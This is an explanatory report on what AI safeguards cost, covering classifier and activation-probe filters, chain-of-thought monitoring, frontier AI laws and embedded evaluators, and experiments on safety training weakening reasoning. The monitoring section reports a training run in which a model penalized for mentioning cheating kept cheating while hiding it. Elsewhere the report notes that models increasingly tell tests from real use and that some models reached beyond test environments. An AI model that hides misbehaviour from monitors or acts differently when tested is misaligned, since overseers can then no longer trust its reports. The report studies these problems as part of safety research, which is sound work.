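A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together. The new classifier was harder to fool but needed 50 percent more computation.

The team then began screening every conversation with a small classifier, which passed about 10 percent of the traffic to a larger one. Because a flag led to a second check instead of a refusal, the small classifier could raise many false alarms without annoying users. The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the larger one. Screening 100 exchanges therefore cost as much as 33 full checks, and the ten passed on added ten more, for a total of 43 instead of the previous 100. The team had also moved to newer models and improved the software that runs them. Together, these changes cut the cost by a factor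 of 5.4.

In the final version, an activation probe screens traffic first and passes 5.5 percent of it to the larger classifier. The system then averages the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

| Version | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Refusals (percent of customer traffic) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073 |
| One classifier reading both | 150 | 0.038 |
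| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the older safeguard's computation, not of Claude's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system adds roughly 1 percent to Claude's own computation, which fits fairly well with 3.5 percent of 23.7 percent, or 0.8 percent. The 1 percent assumes that the system is guarding Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. The researchers tried the system out on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the overhead was probably above 1 percent because that model uses less computation and the same classifier adds proportionally more to it.

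Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent of requests. The lower figure, about one request in 2,000, comes from a month-long "shadow deployment," in which a system judges real traffic without blocking it. But when Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073 percent, so most of the improvement came before they changed the design. The probe seems to have raised refusals slightly, from 0.036 to 0.05 percent.

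The version that used the least computation was also the hardest to break. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on it, made about 198,000 attempts, and found one serious weakness. A year of engineering produced more safety for much less computation, whereas in the simplest race models a developer gets more safety only by giving up speed. The table doesn't include the engineers' time.

### Why probes need so little computation

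A separate classifier can't reuse the guarded model's activations as a probe does, so it has to process the whole conversation again. Cunningham and colleagues compare the two using Gemma 3, a family of Google models that anyone can download. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-weight model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-weight model as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

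Google DeepMind found a similar gap when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best probes made about as few errors as a full language model used as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using probes first and sending only the doubtful cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, produced slightly fewer errors than using Flash alone, though the margins of error overlap, and cost about a fiftieth as much. Google has since put probes into the public version of Gemini.

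A probe slows real servers more than you would expect from counting its operations. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured the slowdown at Reflection AI, using the company's model Beam. They ran Beam on four processors and held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 people using the system at once and the probe sharing Beam's processors, output fell by 4.8 percent, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

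Moving the probe to a fifth processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6 percent, but the system then used 25 percent more hardware, so output per processor was about a fifth lower than without the probe. Sharing the model's four processors uses less hardware for the same output, unless one extra processor can score the output of several copies of the model.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

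Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can read it for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitors with access to the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only a model's actions and answers.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the bad cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. One that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. The researchers chose this measure because it doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves, so they could compare different models fairly.

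The most obvious cost is running the second model. This can be far higher than the cost of a probe, as with OpenAI's 20 percent for its expanded internal monitoring.

A developer may also have to choose a different model to get reasoning that a monitor can use. Longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. OpenAI found that a small model reasoning at length could nearly match a large model reasoning briefly, and that the small model's reasoning revealed more. A developer that chooses the small model pays for more computation and accepts a slightly less capable system, a tradeoff OpenAI calls the "monitorability tax."

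To study the tax, OpenAI pretrained models with amounts of compute that varied by a factor of about 100. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks, and compared them at different amounts of reasoning. The size of the tax depends on which models a developer compares and how much each one reasons. OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences. It also left out the extra time people would spend waiting for a small model to finish, which could matter a good deal to researchers who use AI all day.

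So far, OpenAI doesn't seem to have needed to limit reinforcement learning to keep reasoning readable. In two of its large training runs, monitorability rose early and then mostly held steady, though it dipped for a while in one. Guan and colleagues caution that much larger runs could give different results. OpenAI has since released many of its tests so that other developers can measure their own models.

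Developers who rely on monitoring also give up some training methods. If training penalizes a model for writing about cheating, the model may stop writing about it but keep cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes this happening in a small training run that wasn't part of any product, and Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with cheating became 61 percent rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If cheating itself grew by 26 percent, then for every 100 cases at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned.

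Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use this run to explain why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Google probably loses little by not using this penalty, since it failed to reduce cheating. Keeping reasoning readable could still make models less efficient. Guan and colleagues point out that ordinary language isn't the most compact way to express a thought, so a model under pressure to be brief might drift toward a more efficient language of its own. A developer that prevents this gives up that efficiency and can't easily tell how much it would have gained.

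### Saving expensive checks for risky actions

A very expensive check can be affordable if a company rarely uses it. Suppose an ordinary action by an AI system costs one unit, and extra checks make 1 percent of actions cost ten units each. The average cost is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09, a rise of 9 percent. If a fraction *f* of actions cost *k* times as much as usual, the average rises by *f*(*k* − 1) times the usual cost. Making one action in a thousand cost a hundred times as much adds 9.9 percent.

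Supporters of this approach think it answers the complaint that a careful company will lose customers to cheaper rivals. The company could use a slower, more thoroughly tested model, or several monitors at once, for the few tasks where a mistake might be catastrophic, and run everything else at the normal price.

It is hard to know in advance which actions are risky. Suppose 1 percent are, and a detector finds 90 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. It would flag 0.9 + 4.95 = 5.85 percent of all actions, and more than four-fifths of those would be harmless. If each flagged action costs ten times as much to run as a normal one, average costs would rise by 53 percent, compared with 9 percent if the detector flagged exactly the risky actions. The risky actions it missed would get no extra check.

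Real detectors perform very differently on different kinds of traffic. Alfano and colleagues' probe found 93.1 percent of the harmful passages in their test set, while a large language model used as a monitor found 72.7 percent. But the probe also flagged 5.44 percent of the harmless sessions, many of which involved cybersecurity. Among 3,217 ordinary programming sessions, it flagged only 0.56 percent. With a false alarm rate that low, average costs in the calculation above would rise by about 13 percent. A company whose customers mostly write ordinary software could therefore concentrate its checks fairly cheaply, while one that sells to security professionals would pay much more.

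Kramár and colleagues faced the same difficulty, because people who defend computer systems ask for much the same things as people who attack them. The probe the researchers selected for further experiments missed 8.6 percent of short, undisguised requests for help with attacks and wrongly flagged 6.7 percent of short harmless requests that resembled attacks. Its error rate on disguised requests was much higher.

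Anthropic's production system already concentrates its checks on exchanges selected by a probe, but that selection has to be loose. The probe sends 5.5 percent of traffic to a second check and the system refuses 0.05 percent, so about 110 exchanges get the second check for every one refused. Anthropic can afford this because the second check costs much less than running Claude. If the check made those exchanges ten times as expensive, overall costs would rise by about 50 percent.

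These detectors look for people misusing a model. When the danger comes from the model's own behavior, a company can instead choose what to check by type of task. It could require the expensive check for every change to the code that trains its next model. This avoids false alarms, but it depends on staff judging correctly which tasks are dangerous. For example, staff who trusted the test setup could easily have classed the sessions in Anthropic's three cybersecurity incidents as low-risk beforehand.

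Selecting by task may also put most of the burden on research. Suppose AI research accounts for a tenth of a company's AI use, and all of the selected 1 percent falls there. One research action in ten then costs ten times as much, so research costs rise by 90 percent, while average costs across the company rise by only 9 percent. That could slow the research that determines how fast the company's models improve.

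### Which of these costs reach research

Running a public filter first affects customers, who may pay more, wait longer or have a harmless request refused, and the company, which may earn less from each answer. None of these effects takes anyone away from building the next model.

The computing overhead of classifiers can affect research if chips are scarce. Suppose a company uses half its chips to serve customers and half for research, and can't get any more. The 2025 classifiers add 23.7 percent to the computing needed to serve customers. If the company takes all of that from research, research loses 23.7 percent of its chips. With an overhead of 1 percent, it loses 1 percent. These are upper limits, because the company could raise prices or restrict customers' use instead.

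Monitoring a company's own staff and AI agents affects research more directly. The computation itself probably adds little delay. If a probe added 97 milliseconds to each response, as in the Reflection AI test, an agent that called the model 1,000 times in a row would lose about a minute and a half. A false alarm could cause a much longer delay, since an agent waiting for a person to review its work might sit idle overnight.

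The percentages also leave out the people who build the safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues' paper credits 14 of its 29 authors with work on the infrastructure for probes and classifiers, though many of them may have spent only part of their time on it. Still, engineers who can build a probe into the system that runs a frontier model could otherwise be making that system faster. The 1,700 hours of testing take less away from research, because they amount to about one person's working year and Anthropic ran much of the testing through a program that pays outsiders to find weaknesses.

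A company needs to train a new probe for each new model, because a probe reads the activations of one particular model. Alfano and colleagues trained theirs on over a million labeled passages, and each label took several calls to a language model. At Google, training probes on very long inputs cost 22 times as much as training them on short ones. Kramár and colleagues avoided most of that expense by designing probes that could be trained on short inputs and still work on long ones. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs automatically, to search for new designs, and it found one about as good as their own. If this kind of automated search becomes routine, safeguards will need less staff time.

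Overhead figures also don't measure how long a company held back a release while it improved its classifiers. The 1 percent overhead for Anthropic's newest system doesn't include the years of interpretability research that made the probe possible.

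## What legal duties and contract limits cost

Legal duties mostly take up the time of lawyers, testers and policy staff, so they compete with capability research less directly than internal monitoring does. As of December 2026, the main American rules for frontier developers require documents and reports. The European Union's rules also let a regulator take a model off the market.

### What the rules require

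California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. They must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, including how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models to the state, normally every three months.

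SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, but it doesn't set a safety standard or a waiting period. If the developer's framework promises to hold back a model that fails a test, the state can enforce that promise. A company with a strict framework therefore takes on a legal risk that a rival with a vague one avoids, even though the same law applies to both.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The original bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and made the act similar to SB 53. The act still sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53 does, and New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

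The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to document how they built the models, inform companies that build products on them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk." The provider of such a model must also test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

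A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it write a safety framework, in most cases bring in independent evaluators, and send the EU's AI Office a report by the time they release the model. They also promise to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. They don't need the office's approval, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to act against a model it considers dangerous.

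| Rule | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | None |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| EU AI Act | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

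For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. A company that skipped the paperwork to save time could treat the American fines as a minor expense, but not the bad publicity or lawsuits that might follow.

### Estimates of the cost

Nobody seems to have measured what these rules cost a frontier developer. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the AI Act dealt with "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later. The Commission's analysts listed the tasks the law would require, estimated the hours for each and multiplied by wages. For a system worth about €170,000, they put the cost of compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 and the cost of verifying it at another €3,000 to €7,500.

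Applying those percentages to a frontier model would overstate the cost of compliance. At 4 percent of the system's value, compliance for a billion-dollar training run would cost $40 million, but the time needed to write a risk report doesn't grow in proportion to the number of chips used.

An independent estimate applies more directly to the frontier rules. For *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute had several AI models read bills as a compliance officer would and estimate the hours of work. For the RAISE Act, before its amendments, the estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in later years. These are language models' guesses, and the wide range suggests the models interpreted the bill quite differently.

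Even so, the guesses would have to be far too low for the paperwork to add much to a developer's costs. At $200 an hour, the highest figure comes to $562,000. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, projected that the largest training runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027. The paperwork would be less than 0.06 percent of that, and only about 1 percent if the true figure were 20 times as high. The estimate excludes the tests themselves and any income a company loses by postponing a release to finish them.

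Data is lacking partly because companies have had few binding rules to comply with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that most risk management was still voluntary in February 2026, and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn it into law. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. For a company that already writes such a framework, a law requiring one adds less than the full cost of the work. The same report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

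### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic accepted more demanding oversight than either state requires. In September 2026, Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators, citing bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. The evaluators can follow a model through training, see how the company makes decisions about it and speak directly to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that they would also have offices, access badges and company laptops.

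The first team came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had started to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A company of Anthropic's size can easily host six visitors, but answering some of their questions will take scarce time from the people who train the models.

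Embedded evaluators may also learn things that would help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." If that is accurate, full publication would have helped rivals move faster. Without the evidence, however, outsiders have to trust METR's judgment.

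An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had stricter terms. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR's staff have social ties to people at AI companies, METR has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. More money and stricter conflict-of-interest rules could help with the first two problems. The third probably needs a law, like those that stop banks from sending home supervisors whose findings they dislike. Embedded evaluators impose little burden on Anthropic partly because they have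 no power to stop a training run.

A full system of such evaluators would be much more expensive. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Anthropic's share averages $200 million a year, about 350 times the highest estimate for the RAISE Act's first year. But this money is for building a new kind of service, not for inspecting one company. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be allowed to see.

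OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. On September 29, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord has four layers of control: companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of it.

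This is some of the better evidence for Amodei's "Race to the Top," since rivals endorsed a version of the practice within weeks. But several signatories had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments, so they had their own reasons to accept more oversight. Requiring an outside auditor is also less strict than requiring a team with employee-like access. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump called it morally binding.

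### From one company's promise to everyone's duty

Amodei had already decided that publishing information wasn't enough. In June, he called for rigorous testing of frontier models and for the power to block or reverse unsafe releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In his November essay, he turned this into five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) sets out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

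The first would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. SB 53's main public report is due only at release, so this duty would start months earlier. The second would have government agencies or licensed organizations test every frontier model, and the government could block training and internal use as well as sales. The third would require embedded evaluators.

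The other two principles would slow research on purpose. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model with significantly greater capabilities to improve its successors. The last principle would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) supports the first three and likes the waiting period, which he expects would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. For the industry-wide limit, he would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research than block models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities. Blocking depends on contested judgments about risk, which Lifland doubts governments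 can avoid given the current science, though he still thinks they should have the power to block models. Testing is also difficult because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A compulsory test could therefore delay a release without revealing whether the model is safe.

A delay that the law imposes on every company preserves the leader's position, but it can slow the field more than a voluntary delay by the leader alone. If a company with a one-month lead delays alone for two months, it loses first place, but the field loses only one month. If a law delays both the leader and its rival by two months, the leader stays a month ahead and the field loses two months.

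A rule preserves the companies' ranking only if it delays them all by about the same amount. A waiting period would most hurt the company that gains most from using its newest model in research. A rule that caps every model at a fixed level of ability until safety improves would stop the leader first and let the others catch up. Companies that all want a speed limit can therefore still fight over how to define it.

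Developers also can't always arrange a common delay themselves. Amodei notes that some useful coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need an antitrust exemption or a new law before working on safety. That is true of OpenAI's own precautions, but it doesn't settle what competitors may agree on. Amodei's main argument for legislation is that voluntary safety fails if even one company defects.

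Whether Congress will act is uncertain. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports little enthusiasm for the proposals outside Anthropic.

### Foreign rivals and smaller companies

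American law can't make a company in China wait 60 days. If American developers slow down and Chinese developers don't, a domestic rule has the same weakness as one company's promise. The EU's act reaches somewhat further because it applies to any provider that puts a model on the European market, but a foreign company can still train a model at home and not offer it in Europe.

Amodei's reply is to slow China by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping Chinese companies from renting foreign data centers, protecting model weights and research secrets, and cracking down on distillation. That could allow a modest domestic delay. Lifland disagrees with him mainly about how long it would take to make AI safe. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so he wants an international agreement.

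In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor, says the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, and concludes that giving up safety rules can't produce a lasting lead. But the same figures can support the opposite conclusion, because if the lead is only a few months, a delay of a few months could end it. Abiri's argument works best against people who think a lead, once won, will last long enough to fix safety afterward.

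Abiri also argues that good rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty. He cites a pilot of a voluntary American risk framework, in which 67 percent of participants said the framework had streamlined their processes. He also cites a study in which financial start-ups raised 15 percent more money after entering a supervised testing program. Neither case involved compulsory rules for frontier AI, so they are weak evidence that the benefits of a testing or waiting requirement would offset its burdens.

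The other common objection is that fixed costs favor large companies. A bill of $562,000 is about 0.006 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, 0.1 percent for one that earns $500 million, and 5.6 percent for a start-up that earns $10 million. SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its heaviest duties. The EU decides which duties apply mainly by computing power instead of revenue, so a small company that trains a very large model can still face all of them.

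The objection becomes much stronger if the law requires an expensive inspection system. A company just above California's revenue threshold would spend 40 percent of its revenue if it matched Anthropic's planned $200 million a year. Legislators could avoid this by charging companies in proportion to revenue or by paying for evaluators with public money. If they didn't, some companies might stop developing frontier models. In Gan's model, a race with fewer competitors is slower, so a rule that reduces competition could slow the field more than legislators intended.

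### The Pentagon dispute

Developers also restrict how customers may use their models, and these limits can be costly even though they require almost no research. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25 (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026).

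The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

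Holding this position put Anthropic's revenue at risk, including a 2025 Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, but didn't require moving anyone off capability research. If Anthropic would have spent half of that money on computing power for research, losing the whole contract would take $100 million from research, a tenth of what it plans to invest in evaluation. The total loss could be much larger if the designation also drives away defense contractors and other cautious customers. But Anthropic can use the chips that no longer serve the military for other customers or to train its next model.

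The restriction does little to slow AI development because the Pentagon can buy from another developer. For the same reason, it may not prevent the uses Anthropic objected to. If Congress banned those uses for all suppliers' models, the military couldn't avoid the limit by changing suppliers, and Anthropic wouldn't lose business for insisting on it.

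## Experiments on whether alignment training weakens models

Unlike a filter, alignment training changes the model's weights, which hold everything the model can do. Researchers can look for damage by giving a model the same tests before and after the training. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way to make reasoning models safer, defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score, or zero if the score doesn't fall. A model whose score falls from 80 to 74 has a safety tax of 6. This measure leaves out staff time and computing power, which are part of the alignment tax in the wider sense, but it covers the part that users would notice.

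### Early results at Anthropic and OpenAI

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic tried a very light form of alignment in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Before each question, they placed a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. They also trained models to behave as if the prompt were there. They used models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion weights.

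On two sets of Python programming problems, the prompt made the small models worse, apparently by confusing them, and made the two largest models better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size. Changing the format of the Lambada questions affected the scores much more than the prompt did. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger methods might still reduce performance.

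OpenAI used a stronger method for InstructGPT, the early assistant that Leike worked on. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made GPT-3 worse at reading comprehension, choosing sensible endings for passages and translating French into English. They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into this training. The resulting model was better than GPT-3 at choosing endings but still worse at translation and reading comprehension. Penalizing the model more heavily for drifting from its starting point worked less well, because it removed much of the benefit of the feedback and never fully restored the reading scores.

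People who used the models saw an improvement. Evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, evaluators preferred InstructGPT about 85 percent of the time. The benchmarks did not capture this improvement because they mostly tested classification and question answering, which made up about 18 percent of what OpenAI's customers did with the models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent.

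The final training runs also took little computation: about 65 petaflop/s-days, or 1.8 percent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. If Leike's guess that the whole effort cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3 is right, most of the money went to people, data and experiments.

### A large loss in reasoning models

The most striking losses occur in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, a model with 32 billion weights that other researchers had already trained to reason, and trained it further with five passes through a set of 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses.

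The study compared two kinds of safety data. In DirectRefusal, a dataset created for the study, every response has the same short thought followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length about the request. The model was then tested on competition mathematics, other hard mathematics problems, graduate-level science and 1,000 new harmful questions.

| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy (percent) | Harmful answers (percent) |
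|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. Training with SafeChain lowered the model's reasoning score by 7 points and removed only half of the harmful answers.

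DirectRefusal had a similar effect on two other models built on the same base, lowering each one's science score by about 15 points. SafeChain's effects were less consistent. It lowered the score of a model that DeepSeek had trained by only 1 point (two questions out of 198), though that model's harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. The other model, LIMO, lost 8 points and became no safer.

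The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, so nearly all of the tax was lost performance. But the training method was crude, and Huang and colleagues call their two-stage process a simplified version of what real developers do. The safety data contained only harmful questions, so it didn't train the model to keep reasoning well about harmless ones. A model trained on a thousand examples of brief reasoning followed by refusal may well start to reason briefly about everything. DeepSeek, by contrast, says the final stage of training for its R1 model aimed to improve safety and reasoning together.

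### Ways to reduce the loss

DeepSeek's model lost very little with SafeChain, and a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers. Huang and colleagues therefore guessed that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model would write anyway.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on a smaller, 7-billion-weight version of s1.1. Before training, they had the model rewrite the safety data in its own words. When a rewrite was too long or commented on the task instead of doing it, they kept the original text. The model's average reasoning score before any safety training was 57.8 percent.

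| Safety data | Reasoning score, original wording | Reasoning score, model's own words | Safety score, original wording | Safety score, model's own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

Rewriting recovered 77 percent of the loss with DirectRefusal, 58 percent with R1-ACT and 20 percent with STAR-1, so unfamiliar wording explains much of the loss, but not all. With DirectRefusal, the model also became somewhat easier to trick. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests effectively, so a developer may be able to avoid some of the loss by using less safety data.

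*ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model generate its own safety data from the start. On a model with 0.6 billion weights, it improved safety more than a standard reinforcement learning method did, with similar reasoning performance and much less training time. SAVeR² begins with examples of safety-conscious reasoning, then picks training questions of medium difficulty and uses rewards that a program can check.

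A different remedy restricts how the weights may change. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, first run ordinary tasks through the model and record the activations. During safety training, they remove the part of each weight change that would noticeably affect how the model processes those activations. The model lost almost nothing on seven tests of general ability. But they started from models that already had safety training from their makers. One of these complied with only 1 to 8 percent of harmful requests on most of the safety tests, so it didn't need to change as much as s1.1 did.

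Developers can also average the weights of the model from before and after alignment. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), this worked best among the remedies in an early comparison, though a slight loss remained. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026) got better results, with some averaged models more accurate than either of the two they came from. Averaging also repaired much of the damage to calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. That damage doesn't show up in an accuracy score, so a developer who checks only accuracy could wrongly conclude that alignment hadn't weakened the model.

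The tax still appears in some experiments. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights to prefer some answers over others and tested it on three narrow tasks. Its score for extracting information stayed within 5 points of where it began, its score for producing structured data fell a little, and its score for routing fell severely. Some of the routing errors were in formatting rather than content, and a cruder scoring method would have made the model appear to have collapsed. An average over many tasks could hide these differences.

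### The geometry of the tax

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory of why alignment training weakens some abilities and not others. It builds on the idea behind activation probes, that a model's activations contain readable directions. In this theory, moving the activations in one direction makes the model behave more safely, and moving them in another makes it better at a skill such as chemistry. Alignment training moves the activations a limited distance, and its effect on chemistry depends on the angle between the two directions.

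Suppose activations have only two numbers. The safety direction is (1, 0) and the chemistry direction is (−0.6, 0.8), so they point partly against each other. To find how much a movement changes either quality, multiply the matching numbers and add the results. If training can move the activations a distance of 10, a developer has choices like these:

| Movement | Change in safety | Change in chemistry |
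|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | +10 | −6 |
| (9.0, 4.3) | +9 | −2 |
| (8, 6) | +8 | 0 |

Training only for safety lowers chemistry performance by 6 points. Changing the direction of training slightly avoids that entire loss but gives up 2 points of safety, and this is roughly what Niu and colleagues' method does. The largest loss comes from the last point of safety, since going from 9 to 10 lowers chemistry performance by 4 points.

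Young defines the tax rate as the square of the overlap between the two directions, which here is 0.6² = 0.36. A developer can get √(1 − 0.36), or 0.8, of the possible safety gain without changing chemistry. If the directions were at right angles, the tax rate would be 0 and the developer could get all 10 points this way. The rate would be 1 if they were exactly opposite, and any safety gain would then change chemistry.

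Squaring the overlap removes its sign. If the chemistry direction were (0.6, 0.8), the tax rate would still be 0.36, but moving straight toward safety would *raise* chemistry by 6 points. Young describes the case where safety and capability point the same way as the hardest one, with a loss of capability for every gain in safety. By Young's formulas, the two would rise together in that case and conflict when they point in opposite directions. A developer therefore needs to know the sign of the overlap as well as its size.

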